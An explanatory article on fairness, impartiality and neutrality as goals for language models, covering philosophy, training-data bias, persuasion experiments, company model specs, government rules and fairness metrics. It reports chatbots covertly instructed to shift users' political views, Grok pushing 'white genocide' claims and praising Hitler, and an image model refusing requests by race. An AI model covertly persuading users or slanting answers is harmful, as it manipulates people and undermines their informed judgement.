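# Fairness and impartiality as alignment targets for language models

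## What do impartiality and fair representation mean for a language model?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people use these chatbots to look up facts, draft letters and summarise arguments. Developers train their models to follow certain standards of conduct, a process known as alignment. These standards usually include some form of fairness, which governments have also begun to ask for. The words "fair", "impartial", "neutral" and "even-handed" name different standards, and a model can meet one while failing another.

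Suppose a user with the account name Yusuf Rahman asks a chatbot for a one-page summary of the abortion debate. The name suggests, without proving, that he is Muslim. People will judge the fairness of the summary in different ways. Some will ask whether Yusuf gets as good a summary as a user called Peter would. Others will ask whether it treats the people it describes fairly, without portraying religious opponents of abortion as zealots or women who end a pregnancy as careless. A philosopher might ask whether it gives due weight to the interests of the woman, the doctor and the fetus, if the fetus has any. A campaigner will probably look only at which positions appear and how much room each one gets.

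A model can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. A chatbot that gives everyone the same one-sided page treats its users equally but misrepresents the debate. If it guesses from Yusuf's name that he is Muslim and adds a paragraph on Islamic law, it has given him a different answer because of his name, whether he finds the addition useful or resents the guess.

### Impartial in what respect, and towards whom?

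The philosopher Bernard Gert (2005) argued in his encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* that we can understand a claim of impartiality only if we know which group it concerns and in what respect it holds. On his definition, an agent is impartial towards a group in a given respect exactly when its actions in that respect do not depend on which members of the group gain or lose by them. For example, a teacher who favours boys when calling on students may still be impartial towards the same students when grading their exams.

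Gert's definition rules out any influence from who gains and who loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), which Troy Jollimore revised in September 2026, starts from a looser definition, in which a choice is impartial if some given consideration, such as a property of the people one is choosing between, plays no part in it. The looser definition suits language models better, because a name can change the wording of an answer even if nothing in the program works out who benefits. If the model is the agent, we still have to specify the respect in which it is impartial, the group concerned, and the consideration that must make no difference.

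"Be impartial" gives a model no instruction until someone specifies what it should be impartial in, towards whom, and which considerations it should ignore. It could mean that the model should summarize equally well for all users, whatever religion their names suggest. It could also mean that the model should allot space to the parties to the abortion debate without regard to which party comes out looking better. The reasons that count can also change with what is specified. Jollimore gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She should choose between candidates on merit, but she should not consider merit when choosing between her children.

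The choice of group causes the most trouble. Gert held that no one can choose it impartially, because impartiality already requires a group. Kant included only moral agents, while Bentham included every being that can feel. Most people fall somewhere in between and disagree about fetuses and animals, which Gert thought helps explain the dispute over abortion. So a developer who tells a model to be impartial towards everyone affected by abortion still has to decide whether a fetus counts as someone, and that decision is a position in the debate Yusuf asked about.

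Impartiality in this formal sense also does not guarantee good conduct. Jollimore imagines a deranged killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity and is impartial with respect to their jobs and religion. In a milder case, a father who has promised an heirloom several times to one of his two sons tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it, which is impartial but wrong. Gert's favourite example was a disgruntled baseball umpire who shrinks and widens the strike zone every few innings without caring which team it helps. His inconsistency makes him a bad umpire, but he is impartial between the teams. Language models can be inconsistent in a similar way, because they generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently twice. A difference between Yusuf's page and Peter's is therefore evidence of partiality only if it still follows the names when the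 requests are repeated many times.

A factually accurate text can still be partial. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some accounts came from Wikipedia and others from GPT-4o, which wrote them with a default, a liberal or a conservative framing. All were factually accurate. Compared with Wikipedia readers, those who read the liberal version reported opinions on related issues that were 0.21 points more liberal on a five-point scale, and those who read the conservative version reported opinions that were 0.11 points more conservative. A summary of the abortion debate could likewise favor one side without saying anything false.

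A model cannot become impartial by keeping quiet, either. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and that a chatbot which refuses only one side's requests is biased across its answers as a whole, even if each refusal looks bland. Developers could also try to build a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, notes that they could train for this by penalising every shift in users' voting intentions, but that the resulting chatbot would hide good arguments or lie to prevent such shifts. This seems to be a decisive objection to the goal of having no effect on users' views, but it leaves open which effects are acceptable.

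### Neighbouring words

It helps to distinguish impartiality from neutrality, though writers on AI often treat them as the same thing. Fisher and colleagues, for instance, define political neutrality as being impartial between viewpoints. Impartiality means that a given consideration does not influence how one treats the members of a given group, who may be users, patients or job applicants with no rival views. Neutrality means favouring none of a set of competing views, whether in one's reasons, procedure or effects. A chatbot that argues against abortion to every user who raises the subject is impartial between its users but not neutral on abortion.

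Even-handedness is narrower and easier to check. It means helping opposing sides equally willingly, with responses of equal quality and depth. If one user wants a speech for a pro-life rally and another wants one for a pro-choice rally, an even-handed model writes both equally well. The effect may still not be neutral, since the side with fewer speechwriters gains more from the help.

Fairness is the broadest of these words and the only one that is clearly a term of praise. To call a treatment fair is to judge that people got what they were owed, which may differ from person to person. Jollimore takes from Ronald Dworkin a distinction between treating people equally and treating them as equals. A judge who gives every defendant a year in prison, guilty or innocent, does only the first. Cottingham (1998), in the Routledge encyclopedia entry *Impartiality*, describes a tradition going back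 to Kant that derives the demand for impartiality from fairness and equal respect for persons. On that view, fairness comes first, and we can use it to judge which of the many possible kinds of impartiality are worth having.

"Representation" can mean depicting a group, as a portrait does, or standing in for it, as a member of parliament does. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) involves both. It cites earlier findings that language models often associate Muslims with violence, which is a fault of depiction. Its own experiment concerns standing in. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 41 models 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 American voters and told each model to answer as a voter. Every model's answers fell on the Democratic side of the scale.

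The two faults need different remedies because a model can have either one without the other. It could describe conservative Muslims courteously and still never give an answer that most of them would endorse. A model that exactly matched a population's opinions, including its prejudices, could still write stories full of stereotypes.

### Where a model's leanings come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents, so whatever is common in the collection becomes likely in the output. The resulting base model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the collections behind three openly documented model families. Only about 5% of the pretraining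 documents leaned politically either way, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* argues from six studies that state control of the press already affects what models write, through their training data. In an audit described in Good Authority, a political science publication, researchers asked GPT-5.5 about the politics of 38 countries, in English and in each country's own language. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power.

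The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model does the same prediction task on a much smaller set of example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. Ceron and colleagues could inspect the later training data of only one model, OLMo 3. Political documents were rarer in its fine-tuning set than in its pretraining data, but the left-leaning ones outnumbered the others by about six to one.

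Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score that predicts people's preference. The developers then adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this procedure approximates:

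π_tuned(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward model's score, β sets how much the score counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model finds two answers equally likely and β times the difference in their scores is 1, the tuned model is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer as the other. An answer that the starting model almost never gives stays rare unless its score is very high. The tuned model therefore reflects both the preferences of the people who compared answers and the tendencies of the starting model.

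The reward model also has tendencies of its own, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same human comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The team then trained its own reward models on identical data and found that the difference was hard to remove by adding more data.

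Researchers disagree about which training stage most affects a model's political leaning. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on the voter survey. The base models sat mostly near the centre and the tuned ones close to strong Democrats, so the team attributes the leaning mainly to the later stages. Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already leaned the same way, and that the stances in OLMo 3's pretraining data had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of its base model. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because base models answer survey questions erratically, which would pull their measured position towards the middle, and both teams found a stronger signal after tuning. A correlation over eight policy issues also cannot establish that changing the data would change the model.

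The system prompt comes last. It is text that the chatbot's operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. A company can rewrite it in minutes, without any training. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe how the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment in May 2025. They use the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer their users' beliefs through system prompts or training.

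### Can a slanted model change minds?

A slant matters more in a popular chatbot than in one person. The next person someone talks to will probably have a different slant, but the chatbot repeats its own in millions of conversations, with nothing to offset it. Whoever controls the system prompt can also change what all those users read at once. The measured effect on opinion depends a good deal on how researchers test for it.

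In an early experiment, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's budget as if they were its mayor, then discuss the split with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. For some participants, the researchers had secretly given the chatbot a political slant. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services' share by an average of 5.5.

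Aldahoul and colleagues later tested deliberate slant separately from the leanings a model has anyway. Their 1,523 participants discussed gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with chatbots for three minutes a topic. Models with a system prompt telling them to argue one side moved people over 10 percentage points more than the same models did without it. Without the instruction, the models had no detectable effect, although the researchers had picked them for their leanings on each topic. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o's default summaries left readers 0.1 points more liberal than Wikipedia did. That finding is fragile, because the effect disappeared when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. For now, the evidence that models sway people without anyone intending it is much weaker than the evidence that they can do so on instruction.

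Even deliberate slant persuades much less in ordinary use than in an openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it and then used it for eight more. For one group, the system prompt told the chatbot to argue against each user's existing view on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the plain version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in votes for a hypothetical payment of $1,500 a month.

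The covert version had few chances to persuade. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so. Among those who did, views shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than after an open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is a weak argument. The slant came only from a system prompt, so a company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect. Even a shift of one percentage point would be 10,000 people for every million users, enough to matter in a close election, though the estimate for votes was too imprecise to rule out zero.

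Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But noticing a slant may not protect people from it. In the budget experiment, Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised the slant were swayed about as much as those who did not. An explicit warning seems to work better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that telling people a model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive to them. The chatbot in that experiment was arguing against misconceptions, so a reputation for bias also makes a model worse at correcting false beliefs.

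## What do developers and governments ask of models?

Whoever trains a chatbot or writes its system prompt largely decides how it will handle a request like Yusuf's. Several companies now publish a model specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI has had one, the Model Spec, since May 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its version a constitution, and Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

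Companies use these documents in training. Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the constitution directly shapes what Claude does, although Claude's answers may not always live up to it. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the Spec much better in February 2025 than its best system had in May 2024, but still had plenty of room to improve. The documents are therefore better evidence of what a company wants than of what its models do.

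### Treating people alike

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the line "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate." The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, lists it among the default behaviours, which were guidelines for trading one aim off against another. In February 2025, OpenAI replaced the line with "Uphold fairness." Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this among the rules that neither users nor businesses building products on OpenAI's models can override.

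The promotion matters because OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and higher ones override lower ones. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published that February, platform rules and OpenAI's own system messages ranked highest, followed by app makers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which a model may set aside based on context alone. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company renamed the top level "root" and placed it above its system messages. Since then, no one, including OpenAI, has been able to override a root rule from within a conversation, though the company can still rewrite the Spec.

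OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec of 27 October 2025 includes a root-level rule on fairness. It says that a model should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When helping someone make a decision, the model should apply the same standards to similar cases and show no demographic preference unless law or context requires one, as with a service that has a minimum age. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a score out of five for a proof of Pythagoras's theorem by a student called Mike, and the model gives it a 5. If the user then submits the same proof under the name Maria, the model complies with the rule by giving another 5 and violates it by giving a 4.5.

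This is a fully specified case of impartiality, in which the respect is grading, the group is the students, and the consideration to ignore is the name. The rule requires a model to treat like cases alike and puts no condition on results. If one group's proofs contained more mistakes, a model could give that group lower marks on average and still comply. OpenAI also wants its models to report average SAT scores by ethnic group when a user asks for them, so a model can ignore a trait when it judges a person and still discuss how groups differ.

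Deciding which details are irrelevant is the hard part. The example of Mike and Maria gives little help with this, because a student's name cannot affect whether a proof is valid. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in its latest revision have overdetermined answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. This older example has the same weakness. A refuge for abused women that wants help choosing a night counsellor may have good reason to consider the applicants' sex. OpenAI makes an exception for what context requires, but the model has to work out whether the exception applies.

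In two examples about roommate ads, the model should refuse to write an ad that excludes white people but help write one that excludes parents.

American housing law does not explain the difference very well. The Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that state a preference by race or by familial status, which means having children under 18 in the household. In a 2012 case against the website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that the act does not cover the choice of someone to share one's own home. Whether or not the act covers choosing a housemate, it treats race and parenthood alike. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 covers race and not parenthood, but it would be a strange basis for a rule that applies to users all over the world.

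Relevance better explains why excluding parents differs from excluding people by race. A parent may bring a small child who makes noise early in the morning, whereas a person's race has no bearing on what they are like to live with. This explanation fits the wording of the fairness rule, though not perfectly. The word "parents" also excludes a man whose children have grown up and moved away, and a bigot could insist that race matters to how comfortable he feels at home. To reject the bigot's reason, OpenAI has to hold that some preferences do not count, however sincere they are.

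A list of protected traits would do that. Race is on nearly every such list, largely because racial exclusion has done so much damage, while parenthood is on fewer. In the United States, that damage fell mostly on people who were not white, yet OpenAI's example also protects white people. Legal scholars distinguish an anticlassification principle, which forbids sorting people by race at all, from an antisubordination principle, which forbids practices that keep a disadvantaged group down. An advertisement that excludes white people clearly violates the first principle but arguably not the second. The best reading of the pair is probably that users may choose housemates on grounds that affect living together, and that race is never such a ground, whichever race it is.

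### Contested views

The fairness rule might protect Yusuf from a worse summary because of his name, but it does not determine what the summary should contain. OpenAI has a separate default for that, "Assume an objective point of view", which also goes back to May 2024, when it appeared near another default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

By October 2025, OpenAI's objectivity default varied by type of question. A model should follow the best evidence on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. It should generally set out laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. But if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should answer that slavery is wrong. The model should also not invent an opposing view when no serious one exists, so it should just say yes if asked whether tall people should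 be allowed to play sports.

When there are several significant views on a question, OpenAI wants its models to present the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict, because most people in a country may accept a claim that the evidence contradicts. On the morality of abortion, it is unclear what would count as evidential support. OpenAI also does not specify which population's opinion counts. A summary proportionate to opinion in Poland would give opponents of abortion much more room than one proportionate to opinion in Sweden.

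Some of OpenAI's examples concern tone, and the answers they rule out could be free of factual errors. If a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the model should warmly say yes and not dwell on the nation's unfinished work for marginalised communities. If a user asks what a jirga is, the model should describe this Afghan council of elders, explain why people value it and mention that some of its rulings have been criticised on human rights grounds, without adding that modern courts ought to replace it.

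OpenAI also wants models to argue for almost any side on request. A user can get an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys, with no rebuttal. A user can also get an argument that Stalin was a good leader, though the sample answer opens with a reminder that millions died under him. This is close to even-handedness, because the model's willingness to help should not depend on which side the user wants argued.

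Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. On contested questions, Anthropic does start with a kind of person, comparing Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. These jobs involve serving people across deep moral and political divides, and they carry norms of fairness, neutrality and professional reticence. By default, Claude should engage respectfully with a wide range of views, give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms where it can, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position in terms its supporters would recognise.

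This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people would rather not hear it. Anthropic warns against false balance, which means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one.

Judges, mediators and civil servants each fit a different part of what developers and governments ask of models. A judge keeps quiet about her politics but has to decide cases, and she can rule entirely for one side without being partial. A mediator who did that would have failed at the job. A civil servant gives frank advice and then carries out the policy of whoever won the election. A user who asks a model to summarize the abortion debate needs something like a mediator. If he asks whether abortion causes breast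 cancer, he should get a judge's answer, because large studies have found no such link. Comparing models to these professions helps only after someone has decided which kind of question is being asked.

The companies also differ on how a model should respond when a user asks for its opinion. Anthropic lets Claude politely decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. In OpenAI's example about affirmative action, one acceptable reply is that the model has no opinions on the subject. Both replies avoid taking a side, but Anthropic's seems more candid if a model does lean one way, since a user told that it has no opinion may assume its summary is unbiased.

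Other developers have published less. Google wants its Gemini app to present several points of view on political and similar subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue.

xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok after the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. One version from that July told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. The instruction did include a condition about evidence. But "politically incorrect" picks out claims by whom they offend, so it pushed the model towards one side's favourite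 provocations.

### Who can override the defaults

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that more capable models will need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Neither fairness nor objectivity is among the five values, but OpenAI kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and app makers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

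The fairness rule probably kept its rank too. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, except that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level. Newsroom America's account of the changes does not mention fairness. OpenAI did cut kindness, which was originally on the same line as fairness. It described such cuts as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity, which was cut at the same time, is not a matter of style.

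So Yusuf can ask for a summary written from a Muslim point of view, or for the best case against abortion, and the model should write it. A Catholic charity could build a chatbot that always defends the Church's position. But under the fairness rule as OpenAI worded it in 2025, the charity could not have the model mark down job applicants with Muslim names. If Yusuf asks only for a summary, the model should not slant it towards what his name or earlier chats suggest he believes. This restriction matters more now that the new Spec has a section on using memories and past conversations to work out what people want.

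ChatGPT is a partial exception to this freedom. In the 2025 text, OpenAI did not let third parties customise the app in ways that introduce biases or omissions and so undermine users' ability to reach informed opinions. People generally expect objectivity when they open ChatGPT, whereas users of the charity's own chatbot can see who runs it.

### Governments as buyers and regulators

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as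 DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" narrows the neutrality condition considerably. A leaning that a model picks up from web pages, of the kind Ceron and colleagues measured, would not by itself show that its developer had broken the rule. In practice, this part of the order is as much a transparency requirement as a neutrality requirement, because it also lets vendors comply by disclosing the judgements built into a model, for instance by handing over its system prompt, specification or evaluations.

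The order's preamble describes three incidents. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Another model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. A third answered that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first incident was a historical error, and the second was a failure of equal treatment that also seems to violate OpenAI's fairness rule. OpenAI's Spec includes a version of the nuclear question and gives a one-word "Yes" to misgendering as the right answer. The administration and at least one of the companies it had in mind agree on these cases.

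The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. Contracts for language models must require vendors to comply with both principles. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that need more can ask about training, system prompts and bias evaluations. The budget office did not set a minimum score on neutrality tests. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a standard clause for AI purchases that included the two principles. Under the executive order, a vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose its contract and have to pay to remove its system.

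China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots to the public to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health, among other grounds. The same article requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must keep two sets of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it gets from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot comply simply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

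The Chinese rules require models to treat people impartially but forbid them to be neutral between views. A chatbot that gave every user the officially approved account of the Tiananmen protests would discriminate against nobody but still take the government's side. The American order is much narrower, since developers can still sell other models to buyers outside the federal government, but it, too, names an ideology that models should not favour.

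### Who should write the rules?

The main objection to the American order concerns what it counts as dogma. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as parts of it, but names no dogma of the right. Some of what it lists can be tested by research. Economists have sent employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compared the numbers of replies. A model that accurately reported their evidence of racial discrimination would meet the order's truth-seeking condition, but an official could still accuse it of favouring a dogma. A vendor who wants to keep a contract therefore has reason to limit what the model reports.

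The administration argues that it is only a customer and may choose what to buy. It concedes in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The strength of its defence depends on how far the conditions reach beyond the government's own use. In a 2013 case about funding for AIDS programmes, the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The effect stays inside the government if a vendor can meet the conditions with a separate system prompt for federal users, but the government's preferences also reach the public if the vendor has to retrain the model that everyone uses.

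Accusations of wokeness have also come up in disputes unrelated to slanted answers from models. In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" as he ordered agencies to stop using its products. That dispute concerned the company's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Leaving the job to companies is also a problem, because nobody elects them. OpenAI revised the Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026, then reorganised it in October. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents, even though they are increasingly important to AI governance.

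OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that publishing the Spec gives people a reference point they can use to understand, criticise and improve its approach. OpenAI also ran an exercise in which members of the public ranked possible answers, and compared their rankings with those its GPT-5 Thinking model produced by applying the Spec. They agreed about 80% of the time, with high agreement on fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech, where a neutrality rule is hardest to apply. OpenAI acknowledged that people can interpret a principle such as helping with any point on the opinion spectrum in several ways, and that different interpretations would produce different rankings. The result shows that many people share the company's judgements, but it gives those who don't no power to change the rules. Publication does at least let them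 point to the rule a model broke, as a teacher could if a chatbot graded a student unfairly.

Conservative critics worry more specifically that the people who write these documents share a political outlook. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of promoting woke AI. The worry does not depend on bad faith, because words such as "reasonable", "significant" and "neutral" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them. For example, many writers would call "fetus" the neutral term in Yusuf's summary, while many opponents of abortion prefer "unborn child" and hear the clinical word as a concession to the other side.

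Anthropic answered the accusation by citing measurements, including a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that had found its model less politically biased than most competitors' models. Meta, by contrast, settled a defamation suit in August 2025 by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the Capitol riot, and agreed that he would advise it on political bias. Bringing in a critic can help catch what a like-minded staff would miss, but a lawsuit is a poor way to choose one, because the critic is then whoever has grounds to sue. Measurement by outsiders is a better approach, since a conservative who distrusts Anthropic's staff can check Claude's answers without trusting the people who wrote its constitution.

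## When should a model treat people the same?

Aristotle held that justice means treating like cases alike, and unlike cases differently in proportion to how they differ. Hardly anyone rejects the rule, because it doesn't specify which differences matter. A firm has a good reason to require a driving licence when hiring van drivers, but not when hiring accountants. OpenAI's instruction to ignore irrelevant details likewise doesn't specify which details are irrelevant.

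Computer scientists have tried to make Aristotle's rule checkable by defining fairness as equality between measurable quantities. They developed many of these definitions for programs that sort people, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. A language model does the same kind of work when an employer asks it to screen CVs.

### Three definitions of fair treatment

Suppose a chatbot screens CVs from 100 men and 100 women for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified.

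| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and passed | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and passed | 5 | 8 |
| Total passed | 45 | 24 |

Demographic parity requires the screener to pass the same share of each group. If Ŷ = 1 means that an applicant passes and G is the applicant's group, the condition is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = woman)

The screener violates it, since it passes 45% of the men and 24% of the women.

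Equalized odds requires equal pass rates among the qualified members of each group, and equal pass rates among the unqualified members. With Y = 1 for qualified applicants and Y = 0 for unqualified ones, the condition is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = woman), for y = 0 and y = 1

The screener satisfies this one. It passes 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants, whether they are men or women.

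No useful screener could satisfy both conditions for these applicants. Under equalized odds, the gap between the groups' pass rates equals the difference in the share of each group that is qualified, multiplied by the difference between the pass rates of qualified and unqualified people. Here that is (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21. The gap disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if the screener passes unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. Passing 45 women would mean accepting at least 25 who can't do the job, and passing only 24 men would mean rejecting at least 26 who can.

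The choice between equalized odds and demographic parity depends largely on how much one trusts the label "qualified". If the label is based on ratings by past managers who underrated women, a screener can satisfy equalized odds while repeating their prejudice. Demographic parity avoids that problem because it doesn't use the ratings, but it also ignores any real difference in qualifications. Choosing either one means taking a view on which differences are relevant.

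Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns individuals. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group. For a man whose CV is x, the condition is:

P(Ŷ_man = 1 | X = x, G = man) = P(Ŷ_woman = 1 | X = x, G = man)

Here Ŷ_woman is the decision the screener would have made if this man had been a woman. We can't tell from the table whether this condition holds. Changing "Peter" to "Petra" on a CV is a counterfactual test, but it checks only part of the definition. If Peter had been a woman, he might also have gone to a different school or taken longer parental leave, and his CV would reflect that. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) object to studies that only alter a model's input, because a realistic counterfactual would change more than the features visible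 in the text.

### Swapping the user's name

People probably ask chatbots to improve their own CVs more often than to screen other people's. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness", to distinguish it from fairness towards the people a system ranks. Stories and advice have no pass rates to compare, so the researchers tested whether changing the user's name changed the responses. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

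The researchers took 1.1 million requests from paying ChatGPT users and sorted most of them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. They then had OpenAI's models answer the same requests as if the user had a typically female or male name. They similarly compared responses for names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

GPT-4o graded the answers. It saw a request with two answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to the woman and which to the man. The researchers hid which answer had gone to whom. When they revealed this in an earlier version, GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference a stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups.

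The score also had to allow for luck. One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a chatbot picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give the woman the teaching projects and the man the engineering ones. Another quarter will do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

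net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

A chatbot that ignores names scores zero, however random its answers are.

On a random sample of requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for each model. The rate was highest on open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. For the newer models, it stayed below 1% on every task. The team found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity. Reinforcement learning seems to have lowered the rates, which were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before that stage of training.

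The results for gender are more trustworthy than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average ratings of human judges on gender stereotypes, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white users. The low rates of racial stereotyping that the team reported may be partly due to GPT-4o missing stereotypes that people would notice.

A name swap also misses any unfairness that doesn't depend on the name. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, in which GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as less educated or less fluent in English.

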